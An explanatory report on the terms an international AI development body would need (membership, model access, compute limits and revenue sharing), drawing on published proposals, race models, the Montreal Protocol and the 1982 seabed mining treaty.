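# Access and benefit-sharing terms for an international AI development body

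## What is an international AI development body, and what must its terms settle?

An international AI development body would be an organisation that governments set up to develop advanced artificial intelligence, either with its own staff and computers or through contracts with companies. No such body exists, but researchers have proposed several since 2023. Two concerns recur in these proposals. Training the most capable systems costs so much that most states cannot attempt it, so they depend on whatever a few companies, chiefly American and Chinese, choose to sell them. Those companies and their governments also compete with one another, which gives them a reason to cut short the testing that might reveal a dangerous system. A body that built AI for many states might ease both problems. Its founding agreement would have to settle who may join and vote, what technology each party receives,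 how much AI anyone may build inside and outside the body, and who gets the money.

Most international work on AI does not involve building it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions an international institution could perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper lists existing efforts for several of these functions, such as the OECD's work on consensus and American export controls on chips, but none for developing or distributing frontier AI.

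The distinction matters because an inspectorate or a standards committee produces little to share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does not need a rule on who owns the reactors. A body that builds AI has a product, and its members will want to know who may use it and who profits. A research centre is more like a development body. Ho and colleagues also describe an AI Safety Project, with large computers, leading engineers and access to companies' models, that would study how to make AI systems reliable. Its output would be safety research, so it falls outside the definition, though the two kinds of institution might look similar. People use the popular label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, for both.

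### Weights, API access and training compute

The body's main product would be a trained model. Developers make one by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The weights fit in a computer file. Anyone with a copy of the file can pass it on, and anyone who also has enough chips can run the model or train it further. Nobody can reliably recall the file once others have copied it.

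Access through an application programming interface (API) keeps the model's weights with their owner. The user sends a request over a network and receives the model's answer. The owner can monitor use, refuse some requests, set the price and cut the user off. This doesn't fully protect the model, because competitors can train an imitation on its answers. Ho and colleagues note that private firms may restrict API access to prevent this.

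Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Compute interests treaty writers because it depends on physical resources that governments can find and count. A very large training run needs many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A rule can therefore apply above a compute threshold, which is a set number of FLOP.

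The amount of compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation between the two changes over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold that catches only the most powerful models today would soon miss equally powerful ones.

### Three designs

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to societies poorly served by the market. They compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, contract with leading developers for suitable models, set prices that poorer users can afford, and help build the skills and infrastructure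 needed to use the models. In a more speculative version, it would offer states the technology in return for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would work better than other forms of development aid, and they acknowledge that a body with a mandate to spread powerful general-purpose systems may also spread dangerous ones.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but one common version is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The consortium would work in one highly secure facility, and its member states would order cloud-computing providers to block all other training runs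 above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. By Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a leading model of the time had already used twenty times that much, so the ban would have covered training runs smaller than some already completed. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs, which cost almost nothing to share with one more state. The paper leaves aside the major question of whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

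In September 2024, Belfield proposed a partnership of allied democracies and Western companies, led by the United States. Governments and companies would jointly fund a cluster of chips in the United States, train a pilot model on it, and scale up if the pilot worked. Belfield compares this with projects run by the largest technology companies and with a purely national project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a commission reporting to the US Congress recommended a national project in 2024, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Belfield argues that allies would bring money, chip factories, energy and talent, and would make the project look less like preparation for a surprise attack. He doubts that they would get votes. The US government would decide, and the others would be informed, consulted and free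 to leave. Because one government would be in charge, the partnership is a borderline case of an international body.

These designs disagree most sharply about how to treat rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China jointly championing MAGIC. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI, unlike particle physics, is a strategic asset and the risk of theft is very high. His plan involves China only in its last phase, as the other party to agreements on monitoring and verification. Other designs start from investment, including a draft "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model.

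### The four kinds of terms

Participation terms set who may join, on what conditions, with how many votes, and how a member leaves. Technology access terms specify what each party receives (weights, API access, research results, chips) and in what order. Production limits cap how much anyone may build. A mining treaty would set these limits in tonnes of metal, while an AI agreement could set them in training compute or the scale at which members deploy a finished model. Revenue-sharing terms cover what the body charges and where the income goes, including whether non-member states get any.

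| | Frontier AI Collaborative | MAGIC | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Governments and companies; may exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends | Open to every state that signs; few take part in the most advanced research | US government decides; allies and companies give views and may withdraw |
| Technology access | Suitable models, with help in using them | Research results for all signatories, after safety checks | API access for users in participating states, or weights for licensed holders |
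| Production limits | None of its own; membership could depend on accepting limits elsewhere | Ban on all outside training above a compute threshold | None at first; other frontier projects could fold into the partnership later |
| Revenue | Public money pays; prices take account of poorer users | Equitable distribution among member states | Companies may profit; the United States gains the most |

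The revenue row is the vaguest, because a finance ministry could not work out its share from "equitable distribution". Participation and access are clearer, and in Belfield's partnership they depend on each other.

The Dutch company ASML is vital to the supply chain for advanced chips. Suppose the United States offers the Netherlands a place in the partnership without a vote. If the offer includes only API access, the Netherlands bears the whole risk of a later dispute, since the United States could cut off Dutch hospitals and firms that had come to rely on the model. If a licensed Dutch company instead receives the weights and sells access at home, the United States could still withhold the next version, but the current one would keep running. The lack of a vote would then matter less to the Dutch, and they might reasonably accept this offer after refusing the first.

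That concession would increase the security risks for the United States. Each additional site that holds the weights would give spies another place to copy them, and a licence holder could retrain the model for dangerous uses. Belfield would therefore have an international agency monitor licence holders, much as the IAEA monitors uranium fuel on its way to power stations. His closest precedent, the programme that built the F-35 fighter aircraft, has three tiers of allied partners, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they may bid for and how early they get the aircraft.

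The same dependence links production limits to money. A state that agrees to stop training its own large models gives up future income and some independence, and it will want compensation for one or the other. If negotiators settled voting rights first and left access and revenue for later, governments would have to judge the deal without knowing what they would receive.

Bargains of this sort are called access and benefit-sharing, a term from biodiversity law. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) and its Nagoya Protocol (2010), a company that wants to use a country's genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, generally needs that country's consent and owes it a share of the resulting benefits. Belfield reads these treaties as deals in which poorer countries supply genetic resources, or safe handling of biological risks, and receive benefits in return. He suggests that the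 public data developers train their models on may be a comparable resource.

The phrase "access and benefit-sharing" comes from biodiversity law and fits AI a little awkwardly. In biodiversity law, the poorer party typically holds the resource and receives a share of the benefits from its use. In AI, the richer party holds the models, so access is itself the main benefit. In return, other states can offer money, chips, electricity, data, or a promise to keep within limits.

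### The diplomatic position in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI, but not about building it together. In late September they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that Washington's uses the term "Super Intelligence" and Beijing's uses "AI". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. No written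 statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over objections from two Chinese ministries reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought an incident-warning system was possible but did not expect talks on technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Developers have asked for more than this, but their appeals concern rules and restraint rather than joint development. Ho and colleagues list a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among the proposals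 for a body that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. On 22 November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged researchers to leave the "default path", but VOA's report of his essay does not mention a joint developer.

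## Why would a state join, and when would it stay out?

A state has reason to join the body when membership is worth more to it than staying out. Members could gain access to the body's models, a share of its income, a say in its decisions and some protection against dangerous AI development elsewhere. A government must weigh these benefits against its outside option, which is what it can expect as a non-member. That includes anything it would give up by joining, such as the freedom to train its own large models.

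A state deciding whether to join should assume that the other members will carry on without it. If fifty governments already run a careful joint project, the fifty-first is safer whether or not it signs. Lower risk is therefore a reason to join only to the extent that the state's own membership reduces the risk further. That reduction is close to zero for a small state, but it could be the largest benefit of joining for the United States or China, whose companies compete at the frontier.

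### Leaders, chip suppliers and everyone else

The United States and China have the best alternatives to joining because they can already build what the body would build. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, named them as the two main frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates hoping to catch up. A leading state that joined would put revenue and perhaps a military advantage at risk. In return, it would most want restraint from its rival, which has little precedent. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States refused the 1982 terms for seabed mining but took the lead in founding Intelsat, so whether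 it would join may depend heavily on the terms.

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each supply something that makers of advanced chips cannot easily replace, and the United States has had to coordinate its chip restrictions on China with all four. Emery-Xu and colleagues call such points in the supply chain "chokepoints" and count them among the few features of AI that make international governance easier. A supplier such as the Netherlands could therefore ask for more than API access. Its main worry is probably losing customers if the body took sides.

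Most states have neither leading developers nor a chokepoint. They would gain a lot from access and lose little by promising not to train frontier models, since few of them could afford to. Their bargaining power is weak but not always absent. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes poorer countries choosing between American and Chinese suppliers under growing pressure from both. It suggests that India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, might use its size to demand better terms.

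### One offer, three answers

This example uses invented numbers. The possible members are one leading state, one chip-supplying state and ten others, and all of them score their options on the same scale. Under an equal offer, every member has one vote, and the leading and chip-supplying states, which are richer, pay for a transfer to the other ten. Under an investor offer, members get votes according to how much they invest, and each gets back income equal to what it pays in.

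| | Leading state | Chip-supplying state | Each of the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Lower risk from its own joining | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Net money, equal offer | −18 | −2 | +2 |
| Influence, equal offer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Membership, equal offer** | **17** | **10** | **9** |
| Net money, investor offer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence, investor offer | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Membership, investor offer** | **40** | **12** | **6** |
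| **Outside option** | **36** | **9** | **5** |

Under the equal offer, the ten poorer states and the chip supplier would want to join, but the leading state would not, because it would get 17 by joining and 36 by staying out. Its refusal would also make the offer unattractive to the others, because it was to provide 18 of the 20 units they would receive.

Ending the transfer alone would raise the leading state's score to 35, one short of what it needs to join. Weighted votes alone would raise it only to 22. With both changes, it reaches 40 and joins. The ten other states would still join, but their margin falls from four units to one. If better free models raised their outside option from 5 to 7, they would reject the investor offer but would still have accepted the equal offer. Terms that bring in the leading state can therefore leave the others with little to gain from joining, depending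 on what they can get elsewhere.

### What non-members can already get

Most governments, firms and individuals can buy access to leading models without a treaty. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in every United Nations member state except Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Google and Anthropic had similar exclusions. Price was the larger obstacle. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Sending a million tokens (fragments of text) to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and receiving a million back cost about $18, or 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, so a discount from the body might not stay attractive for long.

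Free models are another alternative, since some developers publish their models' weights. Users in over 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 and similar models hundreds of millions of times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Like the licensed Dutch company in the earlier example, a state with its own copy is safe from a cut-off but has no guarantee of getting the next version.

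The United States and China also make their own offers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications, with federal financing. In the same week China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China had already promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and access to AI products in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. American funding for this purpose had been modest. The US export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, and a State Department partnership pledged $100 million for access and training.

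Any supplier can withdraw access, and terms can change quickly, as they did in November 2026 when the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. The body could compete by offering a legal right to continued access, or models better than any that companies sell openly. Cheap access to an ordinary model would probably not be enough to persuade a state to join.

### Free riding and the Montreal Protocol

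Even a state that values the body's work may prefer to let others do it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no higher authority can force a state to sign. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, such agreements attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than states acting separately would.

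In a second invented example, ten identical states can each take a safety precaution that costs 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would act alone. If four act, each gets a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the four will quit, because the other three would then lose by continuing and would stop, and the state that quit would lose its gain. But a fifth state gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. The agreement therefore stays at four members, although each state would gain 6.5 if all ten acted.

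Treaty writers can add a minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only after a set number of states ratify it. Requiring all ten states to ratify this one would put only weak pressure on each to sign, because the threat that a single refusal would leave everyone with nothing isn't very credible. The tenth state knows that the nine that had already signed would gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it.

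Reserving benefits for members works better. A state that leaves the ten saves 3.5 and loses the 1 it gained from its own precaution, for a net gain of 2.5. It would stay if members alone enjoyed some trade or technology worth more than that. But being excluded from a small group does little harm, so the reserved benefit needs a participation clause to get enough states in at the start. Barrett argued that the two together could sustain cooperation that neither could alone.

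The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both. Its members agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. Members then had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The market open to non-members therefore shrank as more states joined.

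Trade restrictions were only part of the reason states joined. Developing countries with low consumption received ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' added compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty.

An AI body could imitate these terms by reserving its best models, or chips from member states, for members. In the first example, a chip supplier that stopped selling to outsiders would make staying out less attractive to the leading state, which might then join on less generous terms. But the ozone treaty had two large advantages. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would repay the United States many times over even if it acted alone, and manufacturers expected substitutes to become available. A government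 that regards frontier AI as a source of military power has no obvious substitute for it. Open-weight models also weaken the body's main inducement, because it cannot reserve for members what anyone can download.

### Why a leading state might share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing AI. The first is inclusive economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise output and improve services such as health care, but it could also bypass countries without reliable electricity and internet access. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state may share AI to win partners, sell its products, spread its preferred rules or reduce dangers that cross borders.

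The geopolitical motive matters most for the joining condition, because it gives the leading state something in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists unilateral sharing that serves the leading state's own interests among the ways rivals cooperate. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Sharing AI tools for cyber defence or detecting epidemics might serve a similar purpose.

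Advocates of strategic sharing want to go further and trade benefits for restraint. Washington might offer allies monitored access to its best models if they agreed to stop dangerous systems from spreading. It might offer income and defensive technology to a rival in return for verified limits on the most dangerous development. This could make losing a race less frightening and give the leader time for safety work. But the concession has to be in proportion to the request. Subsidies and monitored API access barely change the balance of power. China would be unlikely to stop its most advanced work for those alone, since it would be left with little if Washington broke the bargain. A share of control over how the leader develops and uses its systems might be persuasive, but that is the concession a leader least wants to make.

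Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit sharing. It may be redundant, because markets already spread AI widely. This objection is strong for models on public sale but weaker for systems that a developer or government holds back. Sharing may also be intractable, since companies have few incentives to give profits away and voters may resist paying. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Wider access could put dangerous capabilities in more hands or make competition less safe. Leading states may also refuse to share for strategic reasons, as they do when they impose export controls.

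A state may also stay out because it fears coercion. A supplier that could cut off a dependent state might use the threat to demand diplomatic support, forbid competing models or require exclusive use of its cloud services. If the supplier then withdrew, the state could be worse off than if it had never joined. A state that leads in AI may see this dependence as an advantage of the scheme, but it gives a government that wants self-determination a reason not to join, and a larger subsidy would not remove that reason.

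### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing with a rival could also narrow the gap between the two states and draw the weaker one into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They cite a model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), though some of its results suggest the opposite.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a technology that gives the winner a decisive advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from one to three, which rises at random over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version no more powerful than its knowledge allows. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is riskier than deploying a weaker version that it understands better, and only level three is completely safe. The winner scores 0, the loser scores −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1, where *e* is enmity, or how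 much a state minds losing, and lies between 0 and 1.

If two rivals are tied at level two and both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of −*e*/2, where *e* is the level of enmity. One of them could instead try a cautious deployment that ends the race with probability *p*, whether by victory or disaster, and causes a disaster with probability *d*. It would avoid the expected loss of *e*/2 with probability *p* and suffer a loss of 1 with probability *d*, so the attempt is worthwhile if *p* × *e* is greater than 2*d*. If *p* is 20 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the attempt is worthwhile at any enmity above 0.1.

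The same deployment is riskier for a state that is behind. In one of the paper's illustrations, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for a version one level below the limit. A laggard at level one has only the riskier option, so it waits if it doesn't greatly mind losing or has little chance of winning. If it then catches up, a cautious deployment becomes worthwhile and the danger rises. Dennis and colleagues have this case in mind. But a capable laggard that dreads losing will already be deploying at 11 per cent risk. Catching up lets it compete at 1 per cent, so the total risk falls.

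The result depends on how the race ends. Stafford and colleagues assume that either state could win in any period, however far behind it is, and they call their assumptions on this point crucial. A laggard can gamble only because it can win from behind. If a race ended instead when one state fell so far behind that it gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting near that point, and help that kept a fading rival in the race could be especially harmful.

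There is some evidence that falling behind in an AI race encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. The game rewarded unsafe choices with speed, and its players were not governments, so it provides little evidence of how the Chinese or US government would act.

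Even shared safety research can increase the danger in the model. With enmity at 0.3, the laggard in the safest outcome holds back if full-strength deployment carries a disaster risk above about 17 per cent. A safety improvement that brings the risk just below that figure tempts the laggard to deploy, which raises the total danger. Lowering enmity, by contrast, never increases the danger. This favours terms that make losing more bearable, such as a guaranteed income or API access, over terms that teach a rival how to build the technology.

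### Why a rival might not accept cash

Those gentler terms have a weakness, which another working paper describes. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader hands over older discoveries as it makes new ones. If either cheats, the race resumes. The pact guarantees the leader the final breakthrough, and the laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research.

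When even modest advances are valuable enough that a laggard would never drop out, the pact holds only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race. At three or more, the leader no longer feels threatened and keeps its discoveries to itself. If the harm from losing the final race is only a quarter as large, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear.

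Stafford and Trager compare this with a pact in which the leader pays the laggard cash to stop research. The laggard receives no technology, so it falls further behind each year until it can't restart the race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it reaches that point, so the leader may never offer the deal. Cash pacts do hold in some versions of the model, but they tend to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the final breakthrough is far off. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep to the pact.

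One historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained a claim to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted little more than a ban. They added the promise of technology after other governments, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to getting nothing in return. About 40 states have the capacity to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. However, one historian denies that Washington saw the treaty as a trade, and some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

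API access lets a state use the technology but, like cash, does not teach it how to make it, so a member that had given up its own research would become less able to resume it each year. A serious rival may therefore have good reason to distrust the offer that is safest for the leader, because accepting it would weaken the rival's threat to restart research if the leader broke its promise. Poorer states that never had a research programme would not lose this threat by accepting, but they never had a way to hold the leader to its promise.

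## How did the 1982 seabed treaty combine access, production limits and revenue sharing?

The seabed mining regime of 1982 is the closest resource precedent for an AI development body because it planned for an institution that would produce goods, while most treaties on shared resources set up a body that makes rules or divides a catch. Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea founded the International Seabed Authority to license mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It also gave the Authority an organ called the Enterprise, which would mine, process and sell metals. The treaty therefore had to cover participation, technology access, production limits and revenue sharing together. Annex III contains the terms for miners, and Annex IV is the Enterprise's statute.

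### Pardo's speech and the common heritage principle

In August 1967 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to consider a treaty that would make the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and create an international agency to control its use. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, made the case to the Assembly's First Committee on 1 November. Much of his speech concerned manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records his estimate, taken from a book by John Mero, that a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process and would contain metals worth between $40 and $100.

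Pardo feared that countries with the technology would divide this wealth among themselves, and he thought existing law encouraged them to. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave a coastal state rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper wherever exploitation was possible, so every technical advance could push national claims further out. Some lawyers already held that the whole ocean floor belonged to one coastal state or another. Pardo told poorer coastal states that such a division would not help them, because advanced countries would not leave rich deposits to a state that could not exploit them. He also expected unrestricted mining to hold down prices and shrink the markets of countries that exported the same minerals.

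The General Assembly adopted the common heritage principle in a declaration of December 1970, and the 1982 treaty turned it into law. No state may claim sovereignty over the deep seabed, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it. All rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular regard for developing states. A company that follows the Authority's rules may own and sell the metal it brings up, but it does not have the freedom that fishing fleets have traditionally had on the high seas, where a catch belongs to whoever takes it.

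Every member state had one vote in the Authority's Assembly, which set general policy. A Council of 36 members, each with one vote, ran the system. Four seats went to large consumers of the metals, four to large investors in seabed mining, and four to large exporters. Six went to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked countries, and the other 18 balanced representation among the world's regions. The Council needed a two-thirds or three-quarters majority for most of its important decisions. It needed consensus to adopt rules on mining or on sharing the proceeds, so a single formal objection could block them.

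The members could also change the system at a Review Conference, which would meet 15 years after commercial mining began. If the conference reached no agreement within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments. These would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them.

Pardo had described commercial mining of the ocean floor as imminent, but no company was mining nodules commercially when governments adopted the treaty 15 years later. According to a United Nations record of the negotiations, the committee responsible for the seabed terms knew it had no precedent to guide it and was relying on assumptions that might prove wrong.

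### Two sites of equal value

Developing states had wanted the Authority to do all the mining, while industrial states wanted it only to license companies. Under the compromise, known as the parallel system, companies and state enterprises could mine under contract if a member state sponsored them, and the Enterprise could mine alongside them.

To get a contract, an applicant had to find an area with enough nodules for two mines. It divided the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gave the Authority all its data on both. The Authority had 45 days to choose one part, which it reserved for the Enterprise or for developing states. The applicant received exclusive rights to mine nodules in the other part.

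This works like dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Suppose a company thinks the western part of its area is worth $600 million and the eastern part $400 million. If it submits them as equals, the Authority may take the western part. The company can protect itself by moving the boundary until it would be content with either side. But the method depends on the Authority knowing as much as the company does. A company that concealed its best samples could make the poorer part look more attractive and keep the richer one. Annex III therefore required maps, samples and measurements of metal content, and the Authority could take another 45 days to have an independent expert check that nothing was missing.

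Each new contract would give the Enterprise a site that a company had paid to survey. If the Enterprise decided not to use a reserved site, a developing state could apply to mine it. To limit how much of the seabed one country could take, the Authority would refuse a new application from a state whose existing nodule sites, excluding reserved areas, already covered 2 per cent of the seabed open to mining.

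The Authority had little freedom to refuse a qualified applicant for other reasons. If its technical commission recommended a plan and a Council member objected, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus, without counting the state that had made or sponsored the application. However, a miner with a contract for a site still needed separate permission to start commercial production, which the Authority could refuse if total output would exceed the nickel ceiling.

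### The Enterprise and its money

The Enterprise would have a director-general and a governing board, and would follow the Council's directives. It would start with no capital, so Annex IV required the member states to finance its first mine, including the transport, processing and sale of the metals. They would lend half of the money without interest and guarantee the loans the Enterprise took out for the other half. Each state would lend and guarantee in proportion to its share of the UN's regular budget.

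The United States paid 25 per cent of that budget at the time. If the first mine had cost $1 billion (an invented figure), it would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million of debt. The poorest states would have risked almost nothing, although each had the same vote in the Assembly as the United States. Part XI generally exempts member states from liability for the Authority's debts, but the guarantees were an exception, so creditors could have turned to national treasuries if the Enterprise had failed.

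Annex IV also exempted the Enterprise from paying the Authority a share of its income for up to ten years after it began commercial production. This exemption and the reserved sites gave the Enterprise a large advantage over the companies it would compete with. The Authority also had a conflict of interest, because it would license and inspect its own Enterprise's competitors and hold their confidential data. Annex III barred the Authority from passing that data to the Enterprise, except for data on the reserved sites. An AI body that trained its own models while licensing other developers would have a similar conflict and need at least as strict a barrier between its regulators and its engineers.

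### Mandatory technology transfer

Besides sites and capital, the Enterprise needed equipment that could collect nodules from several kilometres down, which a few mostly Western and Japanese consortia were developing. Annex III therefore required every contractor, if asked, to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". The Enterprise could invoke this duty only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market. The definition of technology covered specialised equipment, designs, manuals, training and the legal right to use them. A comparable duty for AI would be closer to licensing model weights than to providing API access.

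The Enterprise would have to pay for what it received, but the contractor could not refuse to sell. If they disagreed over the price, either could go to commercial arbitration. A contractor whose offer the arbitrators found unreasonable had 45 days to improve it. If it did not, the Authority could impose a fine, or in serious cases suspend or end the contract.

The duty also affected firms that had no contract with the Authority. A contractor could use equipment that it had no right to pass on only if the owner assured it in writing that the Enterprise could have the technology on similar terms. A manufacturer of underwater pumps, for example, would have had to accept a possible sale to the Enterprise or lose the contractor as a customer.

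Developing states had a narrower claim to technology than the Enterprise did. A state that applied to mine a reserved site could ask for technology from the contractor that had surveyed it, but only if the Enterprise had not already done so. The state could use the technology only on that site and could not pass it to a third country. If the Enterprise still could not get what it needed, the governments whose companies had the technology would have to meet and take effective measures to make it available.

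These obligations would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, so any delay in starting the Enterprise would have prolonged them. A 1994 agreement replaced them with a milder rule. Under the combined text in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), the Enterprise and developing states must seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures.

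### What a miner would pay

An applicant would pay $500,000 for the Authority to process its application, then $1 million a year from the date of its contract. Once commercial production began, the contractor would pay the larger of the annual fee and a production charge. The production charge was a royalty, a share of revenue or output due whether or not the mine made a profit. Contractors could choose between a higher royalty alone and a lower royalty plus a share of profits.

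| | Earlier years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| **Royalty only** | 5% of the value of the metals | 12% |
| **Royalty with profit share: royalty** | 2% of the value of the metals | 4% |
| **Profit share on returns below 10%** | 35% | 40% |
| **Profit share on returns from 10% to 20%** | 42.5% | 50% |
| **Profit share on returns of 20% or more** | 50% | 70% |

The higher rate applied from the eleventh year of production under the first option. Under the second, it applied once the contractor had recovered its development costs with 10 per cent annual interest. The 4 per cent royalty fell back to 2 per cent in any year when the higher charge would have pushed the contractor's return below 15 per cent.

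The profit shares were less severe than they look, because each rate applied only to the profit within its own band, and only to profit from mining. Much of a company's investment would go into plants on land that extract metal from the nodules, and the Authority had no claim on the profit from this processing. Annex III divided profit between mining and processing according to how much the company had spent on developing each, although at least a quarter would normally count as mining profit.

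Suppose a company has invested $1 billion, including $400 million in mining. In one of its earlier years it sells metals worth $500 million and makes a profit of $200 million. Mining accounts for 40 per cent of the investment, so $80 million of the profit counts as mining profit, a 20 per cent return on the mining investment. The Authority takes 35 per cent of the first $40 million and 42.5 per cent of the other $40 million, which comes to $31 million. The 2 per cent royalty adds $10 million, for a total of $41 million. Under the first option, the company would pay a 5 per cent royalty, or $25 million.

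If the company had only broken even on the same sales, it would still have paid $25 million under the first option, but $10 million under the second. The profit share therefore moved some of the risk from the company to the Authority. A contractor had to choose within a year of starting commercial production, before it could know how profitable the mine would be over its lifetime. Contractors that expected high early profits had reason to choose the royalty alone, which would have limited the Authority's income from the most successful mines. Contractors also owed national taxes, which they could not deduct when calculating their profit for the Authority.

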